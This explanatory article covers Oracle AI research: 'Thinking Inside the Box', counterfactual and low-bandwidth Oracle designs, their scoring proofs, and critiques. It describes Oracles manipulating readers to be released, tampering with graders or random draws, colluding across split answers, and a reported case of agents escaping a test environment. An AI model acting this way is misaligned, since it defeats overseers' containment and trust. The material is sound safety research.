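# Oracle AI at the Future of Humanity Institute: "Thinking Inside the Box" and the counterfactual and low-bandwidth Oracles

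## What is an Oracle AI, and can one be controlled?

An Oracle AI, or Oracle, is an artificial intelligence whose only permitted action is to answer questions. Its answers affect the world only when a person reads them and acts on them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name, according to the *Oracle AI* reference entry on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about such machines. Most of that debate concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The hope is to get useful knowledge from such a machine without giving it any other way to act.

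Bostrom compared the Oracle with two other kinds of AI in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Katja Grace (2014) summarised for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A "sovereign" acts on its own in the world, pursuing goals that may be long-term. For example, an Oracle might describe a malaria vaccine to whoever asks. A genie ordered to end the disease would make and distribute the vaccine, and a sovereign might start working on malaria without anyone having mentioned it. Bostrom thought that each kind could more or less imitate the others, so the choice between them is about control and has little to do with how powerful the machine is. He also thought a genie looked more dangerous than an Oracle, since anyone who plans to lock a genie up might as well deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints.

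A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome. A system that has one picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is found by multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. Reward is the number that designers build or train a system to make as large as possible. An episode is one run of the Oracle, from question to reward, and nothing that happens later counts for that run. Manipulation means choosing an answer for its effect on the reader or the world instead of its accuracy. If an Oracle's reward depends on how satisfied its users report being, it may score better by flattering an engineer than by telling her that her bridge will collapse.

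In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that a machine which only answers questions still has goals and can still go wrong. A very capable Oracle has to decide what information to gather, how to reason about it, and which of an enormous number of possible answers to give. All of that is optimisation towards a target. A person who glances at a watch and replies "7:30" does not notice wanting anything, but only because the person overlooks the brain and the watch that made the reply possible. Yudkowsky concluded that a powerful optimiser without human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions".

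The argument rules out an Oracle without goals. It less clearly shows that an Oracle's goals must extend beyond the answer itself, since a process can search hard for the most accurate answer without giving any weight to the effects of someone reading it. Bostrom allowed that an Oracle could be either a tool with little inside it resembling an agent or a rational agent that can act only by answering.

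### The case for Oracles

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box* in the peer-reviewed journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. Two years later, Grace called it the main paper on the topic. All three authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded in 2005. FHI closed in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

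The authors start from a particular kind of machine. It sits in one place, so that people can build walls around it. Its operators can reset it to an earlier state. Its background knowledge about the world sits in a separate store, which they can remove or replace before running it again. These assumptions carry a good deal of weight. An AI spread across thousands of computers on the internet has no room to lock, and if knowledge and reasoning are tangled together, nobody can take out what the machine knows about human psychology and leave the rest working. (Current language models are tangled in just this way. Training stores what they know and how they reason in the same set of numbers.)

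Armstrong and his co-authors divide the safety problem into accuracy and containment: the Oracle must give correct, useful answers and stay in its box. They call these problems "strictly simpler" than making a general AI safe. This is believable because anyone who could build a safe general AI could tell it to sit still and answer truthfully, while building a safe Oracle would not solve the general problem. They add that a box gives its operators more tools, because physical controls depend on having one and many ways of shaping an AI's motivation work better inside one. These arguments don't establish how hard accuracy and containment are to achieve.

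Accuracy is hard because useful answers depend on human concepts. Suppose a minister asks an Oracle how to bring road deaths down to zero. Banning all vehicles and killing every driver are both correct answers to the question as worded. To give the answer the minister wants, the Oracle needs to know many conditions she did not think to mention, which include a fair amount of what people value, so part of the general problem of conveying human values to an AI remains.

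An Oracle must also summarise, because a complete physical description of a proposed future would be accurate but too long to read. If a plan has a subtle feature that would ruin the result for the people living with it, the summary will include that feature only if the Oracle can already predict, at least roughly, that it might bother them. Grace raised this problem about genies that describe their plans before acting, and it applies equally to Oracles.

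People are the other weak point. An Oracle that cannot escape on its own can still try to persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky ran informal experiments on this, playing a confined AI over a text channel while a volunteer played the guard, and some volunteers let him out. He kept the conversations private, and people still disagree about how strong this evidence is. "Thinking Inside the Box" also raises concerns about the builders. A group that fears a rival will build an Oracle first has a reason to skip precautions. An Oracle's owners could also use it to gain power over everyone else, even if it obeyed them perfectly.

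### Methods of control

"Thinking Inside the Box" surveys two kinds of methods for controlling an AI. Capability control limits what the AI can do, while motivational control shapes its goals so that it has no reason to cause harm.

Physical confinement is the most basic kind of capability control. The operators put the machine in something like a bunker, with no network connection and no equipment it can move, and leave it one channel for text. Armstrong and colleagues call physical security "reasonably easy" and want it in every case, but they find it is never enough by itself, because an Oracle is useless unless its answers leave the bunker.

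Operators can make that channel narrower. An Oracle that may only answer yes or no sends one bit per question, and it is hard to talk a guard round with one bit. It is also hard to learn how to make a vaccine that way. Patience helps less than one might hope: twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out any one of about a million messages, so the scope for persuasion grows along with the usefulness. The verdict is the same as for walls. Restricting output is a sensible precaution that does not solve the problem. (Armstrong later took the idea further, with an Oracle that chooses from a list of answers judged safe in advance.)

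Resetting the Oracle after each question erases whatever it has learned about the person asking and interrupts any plan that needs several conversations. "Thinking Inside the Box" treats this too as only a precaution. A reset doesn't prevent the harm a single answer can do, and the person asking still remembers any persuasive argument the Oracle made before it.

A more ambitious proposal is to run the AI inside a virtual world, let it solve problems there, and copy out the solutions. An AI can hardly plan against a real world it does not know exists. However, "Thinking Inside the Box" singles out naive reliance on a virtual world as a danger in its conclusion. The simulation must resemble reality closely enough for its solutions to work outside, and each resemblance gives the AI a clue about the real world. A superintelligence might also notice flaws in the simulation, or infer from the problems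 what sort of beings would set them. Operators who had relied on the simulation and neglected other containment measures would then have very little protection left. The paper also discusses ways to check whether an Oracle answers honestly, but does not treat any of them as enough on its own.

"Thinking Inside the Box" is more positive overall about motivational control, which it calls "potentially promising", but says this needs a better understanding of how AI motivation works. Some of the methods are much more developed than others.

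The oldest idea for controlling an AI is to give it rules. "Do not harm humans" is easy to write in English, but a programmer has to define "harm" and "human" in code, and nobody knows how. Rules about space and time look easier to define, because physics supplies coordinates. A rule might forbid the Oracle to use anything outside a certain room, or to concern itself with anything after a certain hour. "Thinking Inside the Box" suggests that "a few good ideas" could make such restrictions precise enough to program. But the Oracle's answers are supposed to have effects outside the room, so a strict rule against outside effects would still forbid answering.

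Learning from feedback removes the need to write the rules down. People reward the answers they approve of, over many trials, and hope that the system picks up the values behind their approval. But it is hard to tell what the system has learned. A system that aims at truth and one that aims at approval behave identically as long as people approve of true answers, and they differ in exactly the cases where people cannot check the answer. "Thinking Inside the Box" gives this method little credit as a safeguard on its own.

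Designers can make an Oracle short-sighted by giving it a high discount rate. A reward that arrives after *t* hours is usually multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is one half, a reward one day away counts for less than a sixteen-millionth of the same reward now. A plot that brings a reward next year is then worth essentially nothing, but one that brings a reward in ten minutes keeps most of its value. The Oracle's answers may also get worse, since such a reward doesn't favour advice that will still look good in a decade. In its conclusion, "Thinking Inside the Box" describes restrictions on time, like those on space, as concepts that still need a firm formal basis.

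The last method, utility indifference, has the cleanest mathematics. Suppose the designers want an AI not to care whether some event X happens, say the operators switching it off. They start with its ordinary utility function U and add a constant *c* to it in the cases where X happens:

*c* = E[U | not X] − E[U | X]

Here E[U | X] is the utility the AI expects if X happens. Suppose it expects 10 if it keeps running and 2 if somebody switches it off. Then *c* is 8, which makes the two cases equal, so the AI gains nothing by causing or preventing the switch-off. This holds only if the designers can define X properly and the constant matches the AI's expectations. Another drawback is that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep its off switch working. "Thinking Inside the Box" lists indifference among the promising methods that need more work. Armstrong did some of that work in a design where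 X is the erasure of an answer before anyone reads it.

"Thinking Inside the Box" concludes that its survey of control methods is "a generally discouraging exercise". It considers the physical methods necessary but not enough, and describes the others as "variously insufficient, problematic, or even dangerous". It still recommends that research on highly intelligent AI explore the Oracle model, because it finds reasons to believe that Oracles are safer than general AI. The abstract is a little more guarded, saying that Oracles "might be safer than unrestricted AI" but remain potentially dangerous. The paper's final sentence allows that the creation of superhuman AI "may turn out to be potentially survivable".

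### Is physical security "reasonably easy"?

This was one of the few optimistic judgements in the paper, and events in 2026 give reason to reconsider it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that OpenAI agents which were supposed to work in isolation during a July cybersecurity test had left their test environment and attacked an outside company, Hugging Face.

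That environment was nothing like a bunker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as isolated virtual computers in the cloud, used to execute a model's actions. The agents could run programs, and they shared an internal service for installing software with many other agents. The FHI paper's Oracle has one machine, one room and a text channel. The incident therefore provides rather little evidence about whether a real bunker would contain an Oracle, and the paper's claim about that may well be right.

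Companies build agents to do things such as edit files and write software, and confining the agents to a bunker would remove most of what the companies are selling. Physical security can therefore be easy in principle but missing wherever it interferes with the product.

In an interview for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a "losing battle" to concentrate only on securing test environments. She argued that developers can strengthen containment, but in six months the agents will be much more capable, and if they have the same motivations they will look for whatever holes remain. Cotra was talking about agents that act, so her argument needs some adjustment for Oracles, which would mainly escape by influencing the people who read their answers. Still, like *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), it emphasizes that containment provides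 safety only up to some level of ability, and that past that level a great deal depends on whether the system has a reason to get out.

### Would containment be enough?

In a January 2018 comment on the LessWrong post *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, Kaj Sotala, a researcher who has written several papers on AI risk, argued that the literature on Oracles has concentrated on the wrong question. In his view, building an AI motivated to stay in its box achieves little if other people have reasons to let theirs out. Sotala said he had looked through four papers on confinement, including the FHI paper, and found only discussions of whether containment is feasible. He thought this would give readers the impression that successful containment was sufficient.

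*Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) lists reasons people might free an AI, starting with competition. A company that lets an AI run its business may outcompete one that keeps people in charge, and the risk of disaster does not always deter companies. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million to a software fault in 2012, but the industry went on trusting software with enormous sums. Some people might free an AI because they think it wrong to confine it, or because they have convinced themselves, perhaps mistakenly, that it is safe. Someone who is dying or losing a war might accept a terrible risk to everybody else for a small chance of rescue. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) adds criminals and terrorists to the list of people who might free an AI.

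A commenter in the same thread countered that everyone who has done useful work on Oracles already regards it as a world-ending failure if several organisations are allowed to have one for a significant time. The commenter said these researchers are working on whether a group with the only Oracle could use a head start of about six months to save the world. Sotala accepted that researchers might privately believe this, but he could not find it in their papers. He was told that they avoid the subject in public because it sounds too much like "trust us, you need to let us run the universe".

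Sotala's charge against the FHI paper goes too far, because the paper does discuss competition between builders and owners who misuse a working Oracle. A year later Armstrong and Bostrom, with Carl Shulman, published *Racing to the precipice*, a model of AI development as a race, which the Future of Humanity Institute lists among its key papers on AI governance. Bostrom's 2014 book repeats the warning about misuse. But Sotala has a point about the emphasis. The passage he quoted from the paper's conclusion is about technical problems, not rivals or owners, and none of the control methods the paper surveys would prevent a second group from releasing its own AI. If the commenter's account is right, this gap is more serious than Sotala supposed, because an Oracle would be a safe plan only while nobody else had one.

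Sotala's 2016 post contains another objection, which applies even if there is no rival and the Oracle never escapes its box. If the Oracle gives good advice for years, people stop checking it. They may lack the time or the expertise, and following its recommendations also lets them avoid blame, much as officials protect themselves by following procedure to the letter. Eventually the Oracle is in effect making the decisions, through the one channel that its builders deliberately left open. Stronger containment does not prevent this. The risk depends on whether the Oracle has anything to gain from how its answers affect the people who read them.

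## How does the counterfactual Oracle remove the reward for manipulation?

A counterfactual Oracle earns reward only in rare, randomly chosen cases, called erasure events, in which no human sees its answer. An automated system then scores the answer against what happens. The Oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In all other cases people read the answer, but their reactions don't affect the Oracle's reward.

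### Origins

The design grew out of utility indifference, a technique for making an AI not care whether some event happens. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced it with the example of an AI that has explosives next to it and a guard with a finger on the detonator. A capable AI that wanted to misbehave would normally disable the guard or the wiring first. An indifferent AI would have no reason to, because it would value being blown up exactly as much as surviving. The detonation would depend on a random event, ideally a quantum measurement, that was almost certain to set off the explosives.

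The adjustment to the AI's utility function works only if it compares cases that are alike up to the random event. In the comments on *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a LessWrong post on the idea, one commenter described an agent that buys a lottery ticket and sets explosives to kill it if it loses. It then wins in nearly all the futures in which it survives. If dying counts for as much as the average of those futures, a losing ticket becomes as good as a winning one. Armstrong replied that his version compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. By then the ticket has already lost, whether or not the explosives go off, so the agent gains nothing from the trick. The commenter agreed.

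In the same discussion, Armstrong suggested passing an Oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of deleting them, and making the Oracle indifferent to whether that happened. A commenter had noticed that making an AI certain of the random event's outcome would produce the same behaviour. Armstrong preferred to leave its beliefs alone, because an Oracle that was certain of deletion would find that something it considered impossible had happened every time a person read its answer. With an adjusted utility function, the Oracle can know that people will probably read the answer.

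Armstrong returned to this idea in a later LessWrong post, *The germ of an idea*, suggesting that an Oracle indifferent to whether anyone read its message would not try to manipulate people through it. One reader said this resembled a proposal Wei Dai, a cryptographer and frequent LessWrong contributor, had made two years earlier. The reader also objected that the more an Oracle benefits humanity, the less relevant its predictions become, because they describe a world that cannot read them.

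A draft paper existed by July 2016. Armstrong (2016) announced it in *Three Oracle designs* and remarked that the designs might need better names. The "Counterfactually Unread Agent" became the counterfactual Oracle. According to the draft, this design could tolerate a slightly faulty implementation, unlike a design that relied on a virtual world and a time limit.

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in November 2017 and revised it in June 2018. The server lists it under the draft's title, "Good and safe uses of AI Oracles", but the PDF is titled "Safe Uses of AI Oracles". Armstrong's announcement, *Oracle paper*, gives the first version's abstract, which presents the problem as one of cryptography. Alice wants answers from her Oracle, but the Oracle must not pass key information to an eavesdropper called Eve. The revised abstract leaves out Alice and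 Eve and describes Oracles that manipulate their users into releasing them.

### The erasure mechanism

Armstrong and O'Rorke start from a deliberately pessimistic model. In this model, at least one of the Oracle's possible answers would lead to its escape if a person read it, and the Oracle is clever enough to find that answer. Once it escaped, it could give itself the maximum reward.

Suppose an ordinary Oracle earns between 0 and 1 for accuracy, and its best honest answer has an expected reward of 0.8. The escape answer earns 1, so the Oracle gives that instead. Better forecasting might raise the 0.8, but rarely to 1, because the answers to most interesting questions are uncertain.

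The counterfactual design changes when the reward arrives:

1. Alice asks a question. The Oracle sends its answer to an automated system, which does not show it to anyone yet.
2. The system makes a random draw. With a small probability ε, say one in a hundred, the result is an erasure event.
3. If there is no erasure event, the system gives the Oracle a reward of zero and ends the episode. Only then does Alice see the answer.
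4. If there is an erasure event, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the true outcome, and scores the answer against it. The episode then ends.

The escape answer may still persuade Alice when she reads it, but by then the Oracle has already received its reward of zero. After an erasure there is nobody to persuade, and a plea for freedom would predict next year's rainfall poorly. If the plea would score 0.1 for accuracy, its expected reward is 0.001, compared with 0.008 for the honest answer. A smaller ε reduces both expected rewards by the same factor, so the honest answer's is always higher.

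This procedure takes away the Oracle's reason to look for a dangerous answer, but it doesn't check answers for danger, so the Oracle could still give a dangerous one by accident.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as a diagram with two versions of the world, the actual one and another in which nobody reads the answer. The answer influences the actual world, but that world does not influence the reward, so the Oracle has no incentive to change it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasure events happen only inside the model that the AI uses for planning. Users would then not lose the occasional answer, but the design also seems to rely more on the model, which has to correctly represent a situation that never occurs.

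### The scoring rule

The argument so far shows that an escape answer doesn't pay. To show which answer does pay, Armstrong and O'Rorke use a proper scoring rule, which is a way of scoring forecasts so that a forecaster earns the highest expected score by reporting the true expectation. Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and let *o* be the Oracle's answer. The score is

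S(F, *o*) = g(*o*) + (F − *o*) g′(*o*)

Here g is a strictly convex function, which means its graph bends upwards everywhere, and g′(*o*) is its slope at *o*. The score is the height at F of the tangent to the graph at *o*. This tangent lies below the graph except at *o*, so the score is highest when *o* equals F.

The Oracle usually doesn't know F in advance. If its answer *o* has no influence on F, its expected score is g(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) g′(*o*), where *m* is the expected value of F. The derivative with respect to *o* is (*m* − *o*) g″(*o*), and g″ is positive because the curve bends upwards, so the expected score rises until *o* reaches *m*, then falls.

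With g(*o*) = *o*², the rule becomes

S(F, *o*) = *o*² + 2*o*(F − *o*) = 2F*o* − *o*² = F² − (F − *o*)²

The score is F² minus the squared error. Suppose F is a profit that is equally likely to be 4 or 8. An answer of 6 has an expected score of 36, while an answer of 4 or 8 has an expected score of 32.

The counterfactual Oracle's reward is I_E · S(F, *o*), where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure event and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is

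ε × [g(*o*) + (E[F | erasure] − *o*) g′(*o*)]

The answer cannot change ε. It also cannot change E[F | erasure], the expected value of F when the answer is erased, because nobody reads an erased answer. The calculation for *m* therefore applies again, and the best answer is E[F | erasure].

### What the proof assumes

The automated grader has to be immune to manipulation, because an answer that could corrupt it might earn a higher reward than an honest one. The design relies on a simple program being harder to fool than a person.

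The Oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw. Armstrong's 2010 construction made an AI indifferent to the probability of the random event, but multiplying the score by I_E does not create this indifference. Under the *o*² rule, the best answer has an expected score of E[F | erasure]², which is never negative, so an Oracle that could tamper with the draw would usually gain by making erasures more common.

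The third assumption is that the Oracle maximises only its reward in the current episode. One reader of the Oracle paper suggested that an Oracle could beat the design by giving the escape answer to every question until Alice eventually reads it. Armstrong replied that an Oracle with an episodic reward would not plan for the long term, since the episode ends before Alice reads anything. The reader objected that this just assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that designers choose the reward, so in theory they can make it episodic, and can train the Oracle episodically if it needs training. His answer is fair for a machine that does maximise the reward its designers write down. Whether a trained model would do so is a question of inner alignment, which the mathematics does not settle.

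Finally, Alice must not ask a second Oracle the same question after an erasure, though she will be tempted to because she still has no answer. The original Oracle's episode is still open, and people will probably read the second Oracle's answer. That answer could then affect the outcome used to score the original Oracle, and reading it would again expose people to manipulation.

A commenter suggested having the Oracle assume that all future answers would disappear too. Armstrong pointed out that *n* erasures in a row have probability ε^*n*, so with ε at one in a hundred, three in a row would happen one time in a million. Under that assumption, every answer would describe a strange world in which Alice keeps asking and getting nothing, and her frustrated behaviour would affect the predictions. Armstrong preferred to make ε smaller and forbid asking again.

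### An experiment with fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rorke illustrated the design with a neural network that learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network had one hidden layer of 128 units. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit, much as an optimistic forecast might attract investors. The new profit was 70% of the original profit plus 60% of the prediction.

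If a company would make a profit of 6 with no published forecast, a counterfactual Oracle that has learned its task predicts 6. When people read the prediction, the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the published answer is wrong by 1.8.

A self-confirming prediction is one that becomes true, or truer, because people read it. For this company, the only prediction that makes itself fully true is the solution to *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which is *x* = 10.5. (This figure is calculated from the paper's formula; the paper does not report it.) An Oracle trained to reduce its error on published forecasts would have a reason to predict 10.5, even though the company would have made 6 without a published forecast.

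An Oracle could reach 10.5 without planning anything, just by correcting its mistakes. If it predicts 6 and sees profits of 7.8, it predicts 7.8 next time, sees 8.88, and continues towards 10.5. The *o*² scoring rule makes matters worse if it applies to published answers. Substituting 4.2 + 0.6*o* for F gives a score of 8.4*o* + 0.2*o*², which grows without limit as the prediction grows. The F² in the score is harmless when the Oracle cannot affect F, but once it can, it scores higher by predicting higher profits and so raising them.

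In the paper's two error curves, the network's error after erasures falls as it learns, while its error on published forecasts stays well above that. More training cannot close the gap, because even a perfect counterfactual answer misses the published profit by 30% of the original.

The experiment checks little more than whether the arithmetic works in practice. The network could only output numbers and had no way to persuade anyone or escape. The experiment therefore doesn't test the pessimistic model, or whether a highly capable system would keep optimizing only for erasure events.

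*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world whenever the outcome depends on what the reader comes to believe, because someone who asks a question knows that they will read the answer. The paper argues for forecasts that remain correct after publication, an idea it traces to 1954 work by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon. Formally, the probability of an event, given that the Oracle announces *p*, must equal *p*. Several values of *p* usually satisfy this condition, and the paper notes that "choosing among them is an act". The fictional companies are unusual in having only one such value.

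This objection is serious for an investor who needs to know what profits will be, but it has less force when people want a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that will prove false because people act on them. If an Oracle predicts that a dam will fail, engineers can repair it, and they need to know what would have happened if they had not been told. If the forecast had to stay true after publication, the Oracle could predict the failure only when the warning would not prevent it.

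### Counterfactual Oracles as supervised learning

The proof applies to an Oracle that already maximises its expected reward, and gives little detail about how to train one. Dai explained much of this in 2019 in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In supervised learning, a training program adjusts a system to bring its predictions closer to known correct answers, called labels. "Online" means that this continues while the system is in use. In Dai's version, an erasure event means that the current episode has become a training episode.

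The label must come from a process that the Oracle's answer cannot affect. The answer therefore stays in a protected system until the label is ready, and then a simple program measures the distance between the two. People preparing the label may see the question but not the answer. Continued training lets the Oracle adjust when the world changes, and choosing the training episodes at random keeps it from treating training questions differently from the rest.

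Dai took the argument for random choice from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had developed a similar scheme called counterfactual oversight. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano imagines a machine that has to make decisions faster than people can supervise them. Before each decision, it flips a coin that lands heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. On heads, it consults a person, who can take hours to reply. In every case, the machine predicts what the person would say if consulted and uses that prediction as if it were the person's instruction. The Future of Life Institute recommended a $50,000 grant, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, for Christiano's research on this approach.

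Christiano's scheme involves a person in the rare cases, whereas Armstrong's keeps people away from the answer in them. The timing of the draw is the same in both. *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the decision to use a case for training comes after the system has responded to it. If the system can't predict the draw, it can't behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Christiano describes this as a formal guarantee, but adds that it is probably overkill for most ordinary systems.

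Random choice alone does not rule out manipulation. Christiano also describes a learner that tries to do what an evaluator would rate highly. If the evaluator sees the learner's answer before rating it, the answer can influence the rating. Dai's requirement that labels be independent of the answer prevents this.

A commenter on Dai's post described another way for influence to return, even if nobody breaks a rule. Several groups might run separate Oracles on the same market, each with its own random draw. When one Oracle's answer is hidden, the others' answers are still public and moving prices, so each Oracle trains on outcomes that the others have influenced. The same problem arises when someone asks a second Oracle. The commenter thought that the groups would need to use the same draw to prevent this.

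### Learning from rare erasures

A small ε lets users read most answers, but it also means the Oracle rarely gets feedback. If one answer in a thousand is erased, an Oracle that answers ten questions a day gets a score about once every three months.

The zero rewards also make the best answer harder to learn. They don't change which answer is best in theory, because they multiply every expected score by the same ε. But under the *o*² rule, if the true profit is 6, an answer of 6 scores 36 and an answer of 5 scores 35. With erasures in 1% of episodes, the average rewards are 0.36 and 0.35. A system that learned by averaging its rewards would need well over a hundred thousand episodes to tell these answers apart, because chance variation in the number of erasures outweighs the difference. A system may also learn to treat a good answer as bad because a zero followed it.

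To keep the zeros out of training, the program can skip every episode without an erasure, so that the Oracle learns only from real scores. Designers can make up for the shortage of scores by first training the model on questions whose answers they already know, then using erasures to keep it up to date. This earlier training also reduces the risk that an untrained Oracle, answering more or less at random, would stumble on an escape message while people are reading. That was already very unlikely, unless such messages are much more common than they seem.

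With both changes, the design looks a lot like the usual practice of training a model and then deploying it. The difference is that nobody sees the answer during any episode the Oracle learns from, even after deployment. The remaining scores may still arrive too slowly if the world changes quickly. Dai warned that an Oracle built with current methods might perform very badly, and possibly harmfully, while adjusting to such a change.

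## How does the low-bandwidth Oracle work, and what can either design be asked?

A low-bandwidth Oracle must choose its answer from a short list that people have judged safe in advance. People read the answer and act on it, and the Oracle's reward depends on what happens next. Every answer is scored, so the Oracle does not have to learn from rare erasures, as the counterfactual Oracle does. However, its answers can affect its own reward, so its safety depends on the list.

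Armstrong and O'Rorke again assume that some message would persuade people to release the Oracle, but that message is not on the list. In the most extreme version, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Designers who want more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The paper gives no method for estimating this length, so cautious designers would have to set the limit well below their best guess.

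The list supplies part of the question and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose L is a list of stocks, and people want to know which will perform best over the next week. One possible reward is

R(*o*) = (|L| − r(*o*)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of stocks, and r(*o*) is the final rank of the stock the Oracle chose. The reward ranges from 1 for the best stock, which has rank 1, to 0 for the worst. Designers could give the Oracle this formula along with the list. Armstrong and O'Rorke think a sufficiently intelligent Oracle could also work out the aim by itself, which would let people ask for things they can recognise but not define.

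### When the answer changes the outcome

Investors may buy a stock because the Oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rorke call a question "top answer preserving" if giving the answer does not change which answer is best. To define this, they add a blank answer, ∅, which means that the Oracle says nothing. The condition is

argmax E[R(*o*′) | *o* = ∅] = argmax E[R(*o*′)]

where argmax picks out the answer *o*′ in L with the highest expected reward. On the left, the Oracle has stayed silent. On the right, it gives *o*′ and people read it. If the two sides match, a low-bandwidth Oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual one.

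For example, suppose stocks A, B and C would return 5%, 4% and 1% if the Oracle stayed silent. The table shows what happens if being named adds half a percentage point to a stock's return, and if it adds two.

| Stock named | Returns of A, B, C with a 0.5-point boost | Reward | Returns of A, B, C with a 2-point boost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.5, 4, 1 | 1 | 7, 4, 1 | 1 |
| B | 5, 4.5, 1 | 0.5 | 5, 6, 1 | 1 |
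| C | 5, 4, 1.5 | 0 | 5, 4, 3 | 0 |

With the smaller boost, only A is a winning answer. With the larger one, the Oracle chooses whether A or B wins by naming one of them.

Real returns are uncertain, so if every stock gets a similar boost from being named, A is a safer choice than B, because A would win by three points and B by only one. But suppose C is a tiny company, and being named adds ten points to its return. C then returns 11%, six points ahead of A, so the Oracle's safest choice is the stock that would otherwise have done worst.

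Armstrong and O'Rorke consider such questions the worst for a low-bandwidth Oracle, because the Oracle is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". The best questions have answers that don't depend on whether anyone knows them, such as which part of a broken machine is faulty.

### Combining short answers

An answer chosen from a list of 32 carries five bits of information. Suppose designers trust any five-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs ten bits. They might ask one Oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest.

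Each half is on the safe list, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If both Oracles are still waiting for their rewards when people read the full message, each could supply half of a dangerous message. Both would get more reward if that message led people to release them. They might not need to communicate if each could predict what the other would send.

To prevent this, the operators must reward the first Oracle and shut it down before they run the second, which they can do only if they can check the first half of the answer by itself. The answer is like the combination to a lock with two dials. If each dial clicks at the right number, the operators can test one number at a time. If nothing happens until both numbers are right, they can't reward the first Oracle until the second has answered.

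A single Oracle poses the same danger if it values rewards from later questions, since it could spread a dangerous message over many answers that are each harmless. Its reward must therefore be episodic, like the counterfactual Oracle's.

### Choosing questions for each design

A counterfactual Oracle can give answers of any length. Armstrong and O'Rorke note that people can also ask it many questions at once and add up the scores. But an automated system must be able to score each answer after an erasure, so every question must be precise and have an answer that can be checked. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be prepared to test it after an erasure. With erasures in 1% of cases, someone who asks about a hundred treatments should expect to run about one trial. If they wouldn't run that trial, the Oracle has no incentive to answer accurately about any of the treatments.

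The Oracle can also report which outcome is most likely and how likely it is. Under the *o*² scoring rule, naming an outcome with probability *p* and reporting *p* correctly earns an expected score of *p*². If the chances of sun, rain and snow are 50%, 30% and 20%, the expected scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the best answer is "sun, 50%".

A low-bandwidth Oracle has to choose its answer from a list, but people can score that answer by their own judgement. Suppose a funder wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed. Funding only the Oracle's choice would leave nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest also funding a project picked at random, and rewarding the Oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one.

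Armstrong adapted this example for a counterfactual Oracle in *Contest* (2019), a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask either design. The funder promises that after an erasure they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The Oracle names the team it predicts will beat the others most consistently. With a million teams, the chance that this team is one of the two picked is only two in a million. Asking for a rating of every team would be more practical, because any pair would then provide a test.

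Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that rewarding an adviser for the results of its advice can fail if those results change what the decision-maker wants or their ability to report it. For example, an adviser would be rewarded for recommending a project that made its judges easier to please.

Asking what would happen under each option and then taking the best one can also go wrong. Hudson repeats an example in which one action has a 50% chance of success and another has a 25% chance, and the predictor's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happens. If it reports both chances accurately, people take the first action and the predictor's expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports a 20% chance for the first action, people take the second, and the predictor's expected score rises to −0.56 because the second action's outcome is easier to predict.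 Hudson proposes using two predictors and scoring each by how far it beats the other, so that neither gains from making the outcome more predictable.

### The winning questions

Armstrong closed the contest at the end of August 2019 and announced the winners in June 2020, in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* Wei Dai won the $350 prize for the counterfactual Oracle and shared the $350 prize for the low-bandwidth Oracle with a user called William_S. Armstrong divided the remaining $300 among other contributors, including $150 for a commenter who found a flaw in chains of Oracles.

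Armstrong thought the best counterfactual entries had the Oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. For example, Dai proposed asking for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, during some future period. If the Oracle's answer is erased, researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the prediction resembles the most highly rated ones. Otherwise, researchers can read the predicted posts immediately and build on them.

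Dai thought this would be safe because the posts would resemble what people would have written anyway. One commenter asked what would happen if another AI would have written some of them to manipulate readers, and Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead. He also recognised that an answer might exploit weaknesses in the program that measures similarity.

In a more general entry, Dai suggested having the Oracle predict newspapers and journals, partly to get warning of disasters. He noted that it would not predict a disaster severe enough to disable it or its scoring system, because it would get no reward for doing so. People who relied on it could therefore be falsely reassured about the worst disasters.

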